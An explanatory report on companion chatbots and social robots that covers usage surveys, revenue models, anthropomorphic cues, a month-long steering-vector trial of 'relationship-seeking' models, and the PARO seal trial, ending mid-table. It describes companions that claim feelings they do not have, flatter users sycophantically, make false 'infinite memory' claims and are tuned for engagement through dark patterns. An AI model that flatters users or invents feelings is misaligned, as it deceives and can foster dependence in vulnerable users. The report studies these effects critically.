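# Sycophancy and engineered engagement in companion AI: how the appearance of a relationship can mislead users

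## What are AI companions and social robots, and who uses them?

Companion AI is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. It responds to text or speech like a friend, a partner or a sympathetic listener, at any hour and for as long as the user likes. A social robot is a physical machine designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or apparent emotion. A familiar example from dementia care is Paro, a robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also includes virtual pets and video-game characters among the AI systems that may become part of a person's social network.

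Some chatbots are designed specifically as companions. Replika gives each user a single character with an animated body and a room to decorate. Character.AI lets users create characters by choosing a name, a personality and a style of talking, and it hosts tens of millions of them, according to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026). Other people find company in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which companies sell mainly for search, writing and work. A user may start with a practical question and end up talking about a divorce. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds, and the distinction is becoming less clear. In July 2025 xAI added companion characters to the app for Grok, its general-purpose chatbot. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), 20 long-term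 users described relationships with Replika and Nomi, but also with ChatGPT, Claude and customised versions of such systems.

### ELIZA

The first well-known case, ELIZA, is some fifty years older than any of these products. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the program in 1966. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) traces the beginnings of companion-like talk with machines to it. ELIZA's most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the typed sentence for a keyword, swapped the pronouns and put the user's own words into a stock phrase, so that "I am unhappy" might produce "How long have you been unhappy?" If it found no keyword, it printed a neutral reply such as "Please go on."

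Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum told the story in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), and he was troubled that such a simple program could provoke this reaction. Companies later built products around the same reaction. Microsoft's XiaoIce, from 2014, was designed for long-term emotional conversation, and Replika followed in 2017 with companionship as its main purpose.

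### How a companion produces a reply

The core of a current AI companion is a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It continues a conversation by generating likely text, one small piece at a time. The model has no fixed name or character of its own and keeps no record of the user between requests, so the app supplies the name and character and keeps the record.

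Suppose a user tells a companion called Maya that an exam went badly. Before the message reaches the model, the app's software puts other text in front of it. This text starts with instructions that set the persona, describing Maya as warm, teasing, 26, and the user's girlfriend. The software then adds notes that it saved from earlier chats and retrieved because they look relevant. One might say that the user had a chemistry exam on Friday. The most recent messages follow, and the new one goes last. The model continues this document with something like "Oh no, the chemistry one? I was nervous for you all day." If the user has turned on voice, a second program converts the words into speech, and a third may move the lips of an avatar, the character's visible body.

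In that reply, the mention of the chemistry exam comes from a stored note, but the claim about a nervous day has no basis. Whether or not a language model could have experiences, there was no Maya waiting for news on Friday. Between messages there is a file of notes and a set of instructions, and the model processes them only when the company's software sends it a request. That software can also run on a timer, which is how a companion "writes first" in the morning.

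Some companion apps present their characters as having lives outside the conversation. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025 and recorded what a new user encounters. Replika kept a "diary" of what the character had supposedly done and thought while the user was away. Paradot's characters had jobs and a home city. Some of the apps also made misleading claims about their characters' abilities, including that they had "infinite" memory. In practice, a companion's memory depends on which notes its software saves and can later retrieve.

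Maya's account of a nervous day is an anthropomorphic cue, a feature that invites people to see a system as human-like. A voice and an invented childhood are also such cues. Sycophancy is a different risk. It is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when this is not warranted. For example, a user who barely opened the textbook might blame the teacher for their exam result, and Maya might agree that the exam was unfair. Anthropomorphic cues and sycophancy often appear in the same message, but either can occur without the other. A chatbot that has no name and claims no feelings can still flatter the user.

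### How many people use them

Estimates of who uses AI companions depend heavily on what researchers ask. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults chosen to match the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Of those users, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, while 5% used AI designed for companionship.

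Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 whether they had ever tried an AI companion such as Replika or Character.AI, and 20.2% said they had. Of those, nearly a third had used one only once or twice, and 7.6% used one daily. Daily users therefore made up about 1.5% of the whole sample. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, since its members had volunteered for an online research panel. In the whole sample, 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite.

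Estimates for American adults vary just as widely. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support and a smaller share used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 27% of adult internet users, but it includes many sorts of social and emotional interactions, such as getting advice on important life issues. A third of that group considered the AI a friend.

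The most quoted figure comes from the survey behind Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), in which 72% of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a companion at least once. The researchers defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Michael Robb, who worked on the survey, told Education Week (2025) that some respondents might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) supports that possibility. It asked about specific activities a few months later and found that only 16% of the same age group had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

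Later surveys give figures in between. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly 32% of all the children. The newest figure comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). In that survey, 33% had used AI as a companion. Users in most countries tended to rate the relationship as middling, though almost half of those in Australia called theirs high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. About a third is therefore a better working figure for young people than three quarters, though it includes a great deal of light use.

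Age is the most consistent predictor of use. Among regular chatbot users in the survey by Enock and Margetts, each extra decade of age was associated with 26% lower odds of seeking personal support. Men had 32% lower odds than other respondents of using a chatbot for personal support, but 51% higher odds of using one for role-play. Using web traffic data, Qian and colleagues found that men made up 68% of visitors to romantic and sexual companion sites. The image of the young man with an AI girlfriend therefore fits only part of the market reasonably well.

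### How the apps earn money

Rauh and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. Download counts overstate how many people use these apps. Replika had more than 30.7 million downloads but only about 542,000 monthly active users, fewer than one for every fifty downloads, according to *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026). Companion apps also brought in a modest $82 million in the first half of 2025, as estimated by the analytics firm Appfigures and reported in Appetizer Mobile's *AI companion apps bring in 120m in 2025* (2025). Nobody outside the companies knows how much general-purpose chatbots earn from the same kind of use, but Qian and colleagues estimate between $164 million and $1.8 billion a year.

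Companion apps make money mostly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. A subscription may unlock unlimited messages, a better model, voice calls or sexual content. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested had their own currency, which users buy with real money and spend on clothes for the character or on generated pictures. HiWaifu, an app built around anime characters, played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat. Some platforms pay the creators of popular characters based on measures such as the number of messages users send.

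Companies earn more from each of these methods when users come back, so the industry is interested in engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product, measured by time, messages or return visits. In the web data of Qian and colleagues, users visited platforms that mix friendship, romance and practical help an average of 16 times a month, for about six minutes per visit. They visited romantic and sexual sites three times a month. Engineered engagement is design or training meant to raise these numbers, whether or not the extra use benefits the user. For instance, Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day.

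A dark pattern goes further and distorts choices or information in ways that benefit the company and harm the user. A common example, which Rauh and colleagues found in their tests, is a subscription screen with a large, bright "subscribe" button and a tiny "X" for declining. The line between a sales technique and manipulation is not sharp, and their annotators sometimes disagreed about where it falls, for example when a character thanks the user for a purchase.

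### Reading the evidence

Surveys show who uses AI companions but rarely how the companions affect them. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. AI use may make children lonely, lonely children may turn to AI, or something else, such as a recent change of school, may cause both.

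The standard solution is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, such as a warm chatbot or a formal one. Lonely and sociable people then end up in both groups in about equal numbers. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would readily produce, the treatment is the likely cause. Kirk and colleagues ran their survey as the first step of such a trial, with chatbots made to act more or less eager for a relationship. Even a good trial can only compare the treatments it includes. If a warm chatbot does better than a cold one, it may still do worse than an evening with friends, and the trial can't show this unless one group spent its evenings that way.

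Studies often report results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. For example, Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of American adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year. That is a rise of 10 percentage points, or 29% relative to the starting share, and a headline could use either figure. Some researchers, including Kirk and colleagues, also use "percentage points" for differences on a rating scale from 0 to 100. An effect of 6 points then means that the average rating was 6 points higher, not that 6 more people in every hundred felt a certain way.

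Since studies use different scales, researchers often convert a difference into an effect size called d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically lie from their group's average. Suppose loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 20, and people with a companion average 46 while people without one average 50. The difference is 4 points, so the size of d is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average person in the better-off group does better than about 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With a d of 0.8, the figure is about 79%.

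Any such number is an estimate, and careful studies report it with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data well. If the interval for d runs from −0.1 to 0.5, the study has neither shown a benefit nor ruled out a useful one. A finding of "no effect" in a small trial often means only that the result was inconclusive in this way.

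## How do human-like cues change what users expect and feel?

Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was only a program but still wanted privacy with it. Psychologists have two main explanations for behaviour like hers. One is that people respond to social signals by reflex, whatever they believe about the machine. The other is that people interpret the machine as human-like, more readily in some situations than in others.

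### Why people treat machines socially

One explanation, developed at Stanford in the 1990s, is that people respond to human-like cues by reflex. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass argued that people treat computers and televisions like real people and places. For most of human history, only living creatures, mostly other people, gave praise or answered questions. On their account, the brain developed quick reactions to such signals and has not had time to develop different ones for machines. A person can react this way without believing anything about a computer's feelings, so Nass and Moon (2000) wrote in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly".

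Their best-known evidence is about politeness. People tend to rate an interview more kindly when the interviewer is the one asking. In 1994 Nass and his colleagues tested whether people show the same courtesy to a computer. A computer taught Stanford students 20 facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated its performance on that same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in the next room gave it 4.5. The computer had no voice or face, and it never called itself "I".

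That experiment had only ten students in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both averaged 5.7. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar suggests that people react socially only to technology that is new to them, in which case the reaction to chatbots should also fade. Alternatively, participants may have been polite on both machines because people now expect computers to share data.

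The replication counts against the original claim that everybody reacts this way, whatever their experience. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which send far richer social signals than a 1990s tutoring program, as *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* points out. But people still react less socially to newer machines than to each other. In *One size fits all*, participants were less considerate towards robots than people usually are towards humans, on a task that measures small acts of consideration.

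Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, set out to explain why people anthropomorphise at some times and not at others, that is, why they attribute human traits, intentions or feelings to something that isn't human. Their theory has three factors:

- **Knowledge about people.** Humans know their own kind best, and a human-like detail brings that knowledge to mind. Eyes or a voice can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*.
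- **The wish to understand and predict.** Intentions are a handy explanation for anything that behaves oddly. When Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues described gadgets to people, the people anthropomorphised the unpredictable gadgets more than the predictable ones, as *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* recounts.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack social contact are more likely to find it in things.

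A companion app can involve all three. The designer gives the character a name and a voice, the language model produces replies that nobody can fully predict, and a lonely user wants company. The theory therefore predicts that the same character will seem more human to some users than to others, while the reflex explanation does not.

Language may be an especially strong cue, because until recently only people could hold a varied conversation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that there is a mind behind fluent text. Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in things like clouds. People can still see the face when they know it is a cloud, and users may similarly still sense a mind when they know they are talking to a machine.

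### Testing one cue at a time

A voice makes a system seem more human. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults use a simulated language model that answered either in text or in text with speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants anthropomorphised the speaking version more. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the same cues on 1,530 adults from four generations in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*. Adults aged 18 to 26 anthropomorphised the system least, but speech had a similar effect in every generation. Speech also made the answers seem more accurate, according to Google Research's summary. Saying "I" had no general effect, which is useful to know because removing the first person from a chatbot's replies is one of the simplest changes a company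 could make.

A cue that changes a first impression may still have little effect on a user's life. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people that compared ChatGPT as text, with a neutral voice and with an engaging voice. The researchers instructed the neutral voice to be formal and keep its emotions in check, while their instructions for the engaging voice began "You are delightful, spirited, and captivating". They found no significant effect of these differences on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

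Claimed emotion has a more specific effect. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of several traits. Their 115 participants, mostly students in Los Angeles, rated it on seven-point scales. The researchers varied warmth and competence for 58 participants, and two kinds of empathy (working out what the user feels and sharing the feeling) for the other 57.

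Maximal warmth raised perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points compared with minimal warmth, while competence made no clear difference. Competence raised trust by 2.3 points, and warmth raised it by 0.6. When the chatbot expressed shared feeling, it seemed about half a point more human but no more trustworthy. Working out the user's feelings raised both ratings. These results suggest that "I was nervous for you all day" makes Maya seem more like a person without making her advice seem any better. Almost all of the effect on human-likeness came from raising warmth or empathy from minimal to medium.

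The largest of these experiments, reported by Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, varied several cues at once. The researchers first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards 68% rated it as human-like and 75% as conscious to some degree, even though the researchers had instructed it not to claim human traits. Yet when participants explained in their own words what had or hadn't felt human, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). A high rating for "conscious" may therefore mean little more than that the chatbot kept up with the conversation.

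In a second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries each used one of four versions of a chatbot. The versions varied two sets of cues, one for presentation (a human name, emoji, informal language and varying response times) and one for sociability (warmth, empathy and follow-up questions). Each set raised the human-likeness rating by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and together they raised it by 0.39. People also wrote more to the most human-like version (d = 0.25), perhaps partly because it wrote more to them. To measure trust, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues let participants entrust between 0 and 100 points to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. The most and least human-like versions received nearly the same amount (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of d = 0.2 or more.

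Some countries differed from these averages. In Brazil, human-like cues made people more willing to use the chatbot again, to trust it and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the presentation cues alone had the opposite effect on all three, although the country's traditions of attributing spirit to objects had suggested that people there would be more receptive. But each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Freire and colleagues describe another cultural difference, which Spatola and colleagues found in research on robots. East Asian participants who believed more strongly that things have spirits were more inclined to attribute thought to a robot, but not emotion. Among Western participants, such beliefs were associated with attributing emotion but not thought.

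Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and none gave the chatbot a body or tested memory, which companion apps advertise heavily. The best evidence on memory comes from a longer trial, which also tested the effects of a warm manner over weeks.

### A month with a relationship-seeking model

Kirk and colleagues enrolled the 2,028 UK adults from their survey in a trial of relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model that shows emotion, discloses things about itself and signals investment in a bond with the user. They used a steering vector to vary this behaviour in precise steps, as a drug trial varies a dose.

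A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates that list in many layers before it predicts the next piece. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one of the layers:

new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector, and λ sets its strength and direction. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it colder and more formal.

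To find v, the researchers used nearly 16,000 examples, each with a reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. A training program adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely. They applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. A test with 297 people confirmed that varying the amount of v steadily changed how sociable and human-like the model seemed, with little loss of coherence.

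Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. A participant who got the formal model might undo the treatment by writing "talk to me like we're close friends". When the researchers simulated such requests, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Turning up the dial also made the model more sycophantic, raising its score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to +1, but people with the warmer models probably still received more flattery. Its results therefore reflect both warmth and agreement. These can have different effects, and when Myra Cheng and colleagues varied them separately, a warm style alone made no difference.

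Participants were randomly assigned to one of five settings of λ, with about 400 people per setting. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional subjects or UK government policy, and to use a model with or without notes from their earlier conversations. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the final session. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

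The main comparison is between the two warm settings and the two cold ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the warm models an average of 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable. They did not find them more helpful; the difference was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −1.9 to 2.3.

Engagement, attachment and the impression of the AI as a friend all peaked at the moderate warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. They suggest that constant displays of emotion and claims of lived experience go beyond what people will accept from a machine. A company that wants attached users would therefore do better with a fairly friendly character than an effusive one.

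The warm models' advantage in engagement also shrank with time, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold models.

### What changed besides the ratings

Both the model's manner and the topic of conversation mattered, and topic mattered more for some outcomes. The table gives average differences in points on 0-to-100 scales.

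| What participants reported | Warm model compared with cold | Personal subjects compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| The AI is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| It is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
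| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The shift from tool towards friend is the largest in the table. It had appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same, but participants on average still placed their AI nearer to "tool" than to "friend".

Their beliefs about AI in general changed too. The researchers asked whether AI assistants are actually conscious, have emotions, know that they exist, feel upset at insults and feel pleased at thanks. Answers averaged 4.9 points higher among people who had used a warm model. Most participants still thought that AI isn't really conscious, and a single session had no clear effect on these beliefs (+0.9). Given the experiments of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, part of the 11-point rise in how conscious AI *seems* may well reflect how smooth the conversations were. This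 explanation is less convincing for the questions about pain and pleasure, which are hard to read as questions about conversational flow.

Memory had less effect than one might expect, although people noticed it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those with the memory version gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. But memory did not make the model more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no effect on emotional or social health. It made the AI seem 3 points more like a friend and 4.5 points more conscious. Among people whose model had no memory, the warm versions still seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones, so a warm manner can be mistaken for memory. The memory notes covered at most a month of short conversations, so memory could still matter in a companion that someone has used for three years.

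### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes between liking, the pleasure that something gives, and wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to play while enjoying it less and less. Kirk and colleagues asked whether something similar happens with AI.

They measured wanting mainly through separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6.0 points higher with the warm models. It rose in all groups over the month, by 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warm models. Meanwhile the conversations became less satisfying, as participants in all groups felt less understood over time, and this decline was also faster with the warm models.

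Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. The statement may have meant something different to them by then, so the rise doesn't necessarily show that they had come to need the AI more each week.

People may not act on what they say in a questionnaire, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time but earned them nothing more. Of those who had used the AI for a month, 44% said goodbye. Those who said goodbye also reported more separation distress than those who left immediately, 65.6 points against 35.9.

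How long people had used the AI seems to have affected whether they said goodbye to it more than its warmth did. The odds of a goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one session, which corresponds to roughly 44% against 28%. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, however, so other differences between the groups may contribute. Goodbyes were most common at the moderately warm setting but also fairly common at the coldest (λ = −1), and on average the warm and cold models did not differ significantly. Some goodbyes are surely just manners, as Nass would have predicted. Among those who said goodbye at the coldest setting, 15.8% felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

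None of this made people healthier or less lonely. Participants did feel slightly better right after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points, but this advantage also shrank over the month. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into two scores. Warm and cold models differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out even effects that researchers would call small, at least for a month of short daily conversations.

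Both sorts of model may have helped a little, or neither may have. To check, the researchers compared the month-long users with people who had a single session. Those who discussed personal matters for a month ended up no better off emotionally than the single-session group, while those who discussed politics did slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations. Again, users were not randomly assigned to the groups being compared. The comparison between topics within the month-long trial is more reliable, and it shows a similar pattern: emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower after a month of personal conversations than after a month of political ones. The difference is tiny, but one would hope that emotional support would help more than talking about politics.

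### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide a minority who react strongly, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking and separation distress had risen or fallen over the month. The combinations give four groups.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers say the 23.0% whose liking fell while their distress rose showed signals of "dependency formation". They calculated that for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person will show this pattern.

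The calculation starts from an odds ratio of 1.28. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 21% of the people with cold models show the pattern, which is about the rate that the published figures imply:

odds with a cold model = 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266

odds with a warm model = 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340

chance with a warm model = 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 25.4%

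The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or about one extra person in 23. For people who had both a warm model and personal conversations, compared with people who had neither, the odds ratio was 1.70, or one extra person in 11.

Being in this group doesn't establish that someone is becoming dependent, because the main analysis sorts participants only by the direction of two trends, with no minimum size. The group includes anyone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point. If nobody's feelings changed and their answers only varied randomly from week to week, each trend would be about as likely to rise as fall, and about a quarter of participants would land in the group by chance.

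In the trial's sample, liking fell for 41.1% of participants (23.0 + 18.1), and separation distress rose for 68.2% (45.2 + 23.0). If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of participants (0.411 × 0.682) would show both. The trial found fewer, 23%, and liking and separation distress mostly moved in the same direction. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many people become dependent on AI, and it doesn't by itself show that a separate group of dependent users exists.

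The difference between warm and cold models is harder to dismiss, because random variation should affect both equally. But it is less dramatic than "one person harmed in 23" suggests. Ratings of the warm models started much higher, so they had further to fall, and distress rose slightly faster with those models. These two modest average shifts will push some extra people across the line between groups, even if nobody changes much. The statistical evidence is also fairly thin. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and obtained p = 0.025. An ordinary confidence interval for the extra share would run from about zero to about 9 percentage points.

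Participants in the trial initially found the warm model much more engaging, but after a month it had left them somewhat sadder at parting and had not measurably improved their health. They were ordinary adults who were paid to take part. People who seek out a companion because they are lonely may react more strongly, as Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory would predict, but the trial did not study them separately.

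### Models are becoming warmer

The trial would matter less if ordinary chatbots behaved like its cold versions, so Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each reply for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.21.

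The researchers also scored their own steered model in this way, so they could place the other models on the same λ scale. The median model from 2025 was at about λ = 0.28, slightly nearer to 0.5, the setting with the strongest attachment, than to 0, the unsteered Llama. This placement is approximate because it relies on one automatic grader and a single reply to each prompt. It also describes models without a persona. A companion app adds a name, a backstory and instructions to be affectionate, which may move a model past 0.5 as easily as towards it.

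Kirk and colleagues suspect that training has caused the trend. Developers commonly adjust models towards the replies people prefer, and usually collect those preferences after a single conversation. In this trial, the warm model had its 11-point advantage at that point.

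## Does a robot's body make the appearance of a relationship stronger?

In the experiments described so far, people used chatbots through text or, at most, voice. A social robot is in the room with its user. It can turn its head when someone walks in, and the user can pick it up. This physical presence seems to make people treat a machine more socially, especially if they can touch it. But a body also raises expectations that the robot often can't meet, and a soft toy without electronics provides some of the same comfort.

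### What a body adds to a conversation

Unlike a chatbot that writes "I'm listening", a robot can also look at the speaker. In *Botson*, Abu-raddaha (2026) argues that voice assistants struggle to gain trust because they lack gaze, gesture and posture, and describes a low-cost robot with a language model for testing this idea. A robot within the user's reach also shares the user's surroundings, so both can attend to the same cup on the table, according to *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026).

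Some robots also seem to need care, whereas a chatbot mostly does things for its user. Users can look after PARO, for example, which is shaped like a baby harp seal, weighs about as much as a newborn child and can open and close its eyes.

Researchers can separate the effect of a robot's body from the effect of what it says by showing people the same robot in the room or on a screen. *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge et al., 2011) made this comparison with a humanoid robot and a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both versions, but when it was in the room, they gave it more personal space and were more likely to follow its odd request to throw textbooks in the bin.

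The robot had a body in both versions, so the difference came from its presence. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* draws the same conclusion from the wider robotics literature. It also cites work in which a physical robot gave people a stronger sense of company than a virtual one, as long as they could touch it. When the researchers restricted touch, the body had no effect or even a negative one, perhaps because people were disappointed that they couldn't touch a robot that looked touchable.

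A body on a screen has an even less reliable effect. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared support agents that had only a voice with agents that also had a virtual human body. On ten-point scales, participants rated the voice-only agents 7.5 for trust and 8.2 for effectiveness on average, and the agents with bodies 7.1 and 7.2. These differences are small compared with the spread of individual ratings, but they give no evidence that adding a virtual body always helps.

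*It Brought the Model to Life* (2025), which summarises earlier comparisons, likewise finds that bodies improve trust and engagement only for some tasks. People also become attached to companions that have no body. They describe friendships with them, confide more over the months and grieve when they lose access.

### When a robot looks more capable than it is

People reasonably assume that something with eyes can see. The robotics researchers Thellman and Ziemke use the term "perceptual belief problem" for the mismatch between what a robot can perceive and understand and what people think it can. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared three robots that looked human to different degrees and found that a robot's appearance affected the abilities people attributed to it.

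The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a robot's appearance as a promise about what it can do. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) takes up his idea and points out that appearance can understate or overstate a robot's abilities. People may avoid a capable robot because it looks like a toy, or rely on one for things it can't do. An older man might assume, for example, that a robot with a friendly face would notice if he fell.

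The same paper separates users' judgements about what the robot can do from their judgements about how to behave towards it socially. Soft fur or a gentle movement can affect both. A designer who adds a feature to put people at ease may therefore accidentally make the robot seem more competent.

A robot's mistakes may not dispel the appearance of a relationship if the robot talks. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) warns that trust can collapse quickly when a robot's social skills fall short of its looks, but the experiments in *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) suggest that speech can prevent this. The researchers first compared a humanoid robot with normal gaze and one with faulty gaze. They then suspected that the robot's speech was preventing the usual loss of trust, and tested this. The robot without faults earned the most trust, and faulty behaviour normally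 reduced it, but a faulty robot that spoke lost almost none.

In that study, speech largely cancelled the effect of a visible error on trust, which suggests that users may not learn a robot's limits from its errors. But first impressions of robots depend heavily on appearance and novelty, and the effect of novelty fades over weeks, so trials that last for months are more informative about companionship.

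### PARO and the switched-off seal

The best single trial of a companion robot gave some people with dementia PARO, a robotic seal, and others the same seal with its robotic features disabled. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) enrolled 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned whole homes to PARO (138 residents), the switched-off seal (140) or usual care (137). Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded the trial.

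Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave the resident the seal and left them alone with it for 15 minutes. The researchers filmed residents before and during some of the sessions and measured how long the residents showed various emotions and behaviours. Care staff also rated how agitated each resident had been over the previous two weeks. The table gives effect sizes (d) after ten weeks, with a dash where there was no object to compare.

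| Outcome | PARO compared with switched-off seal | PARO compared with usual care | Switched-off seal compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | – | – |
| Positive talk | 0.29 more | – | – |
| Neutral expression | No clear difference | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
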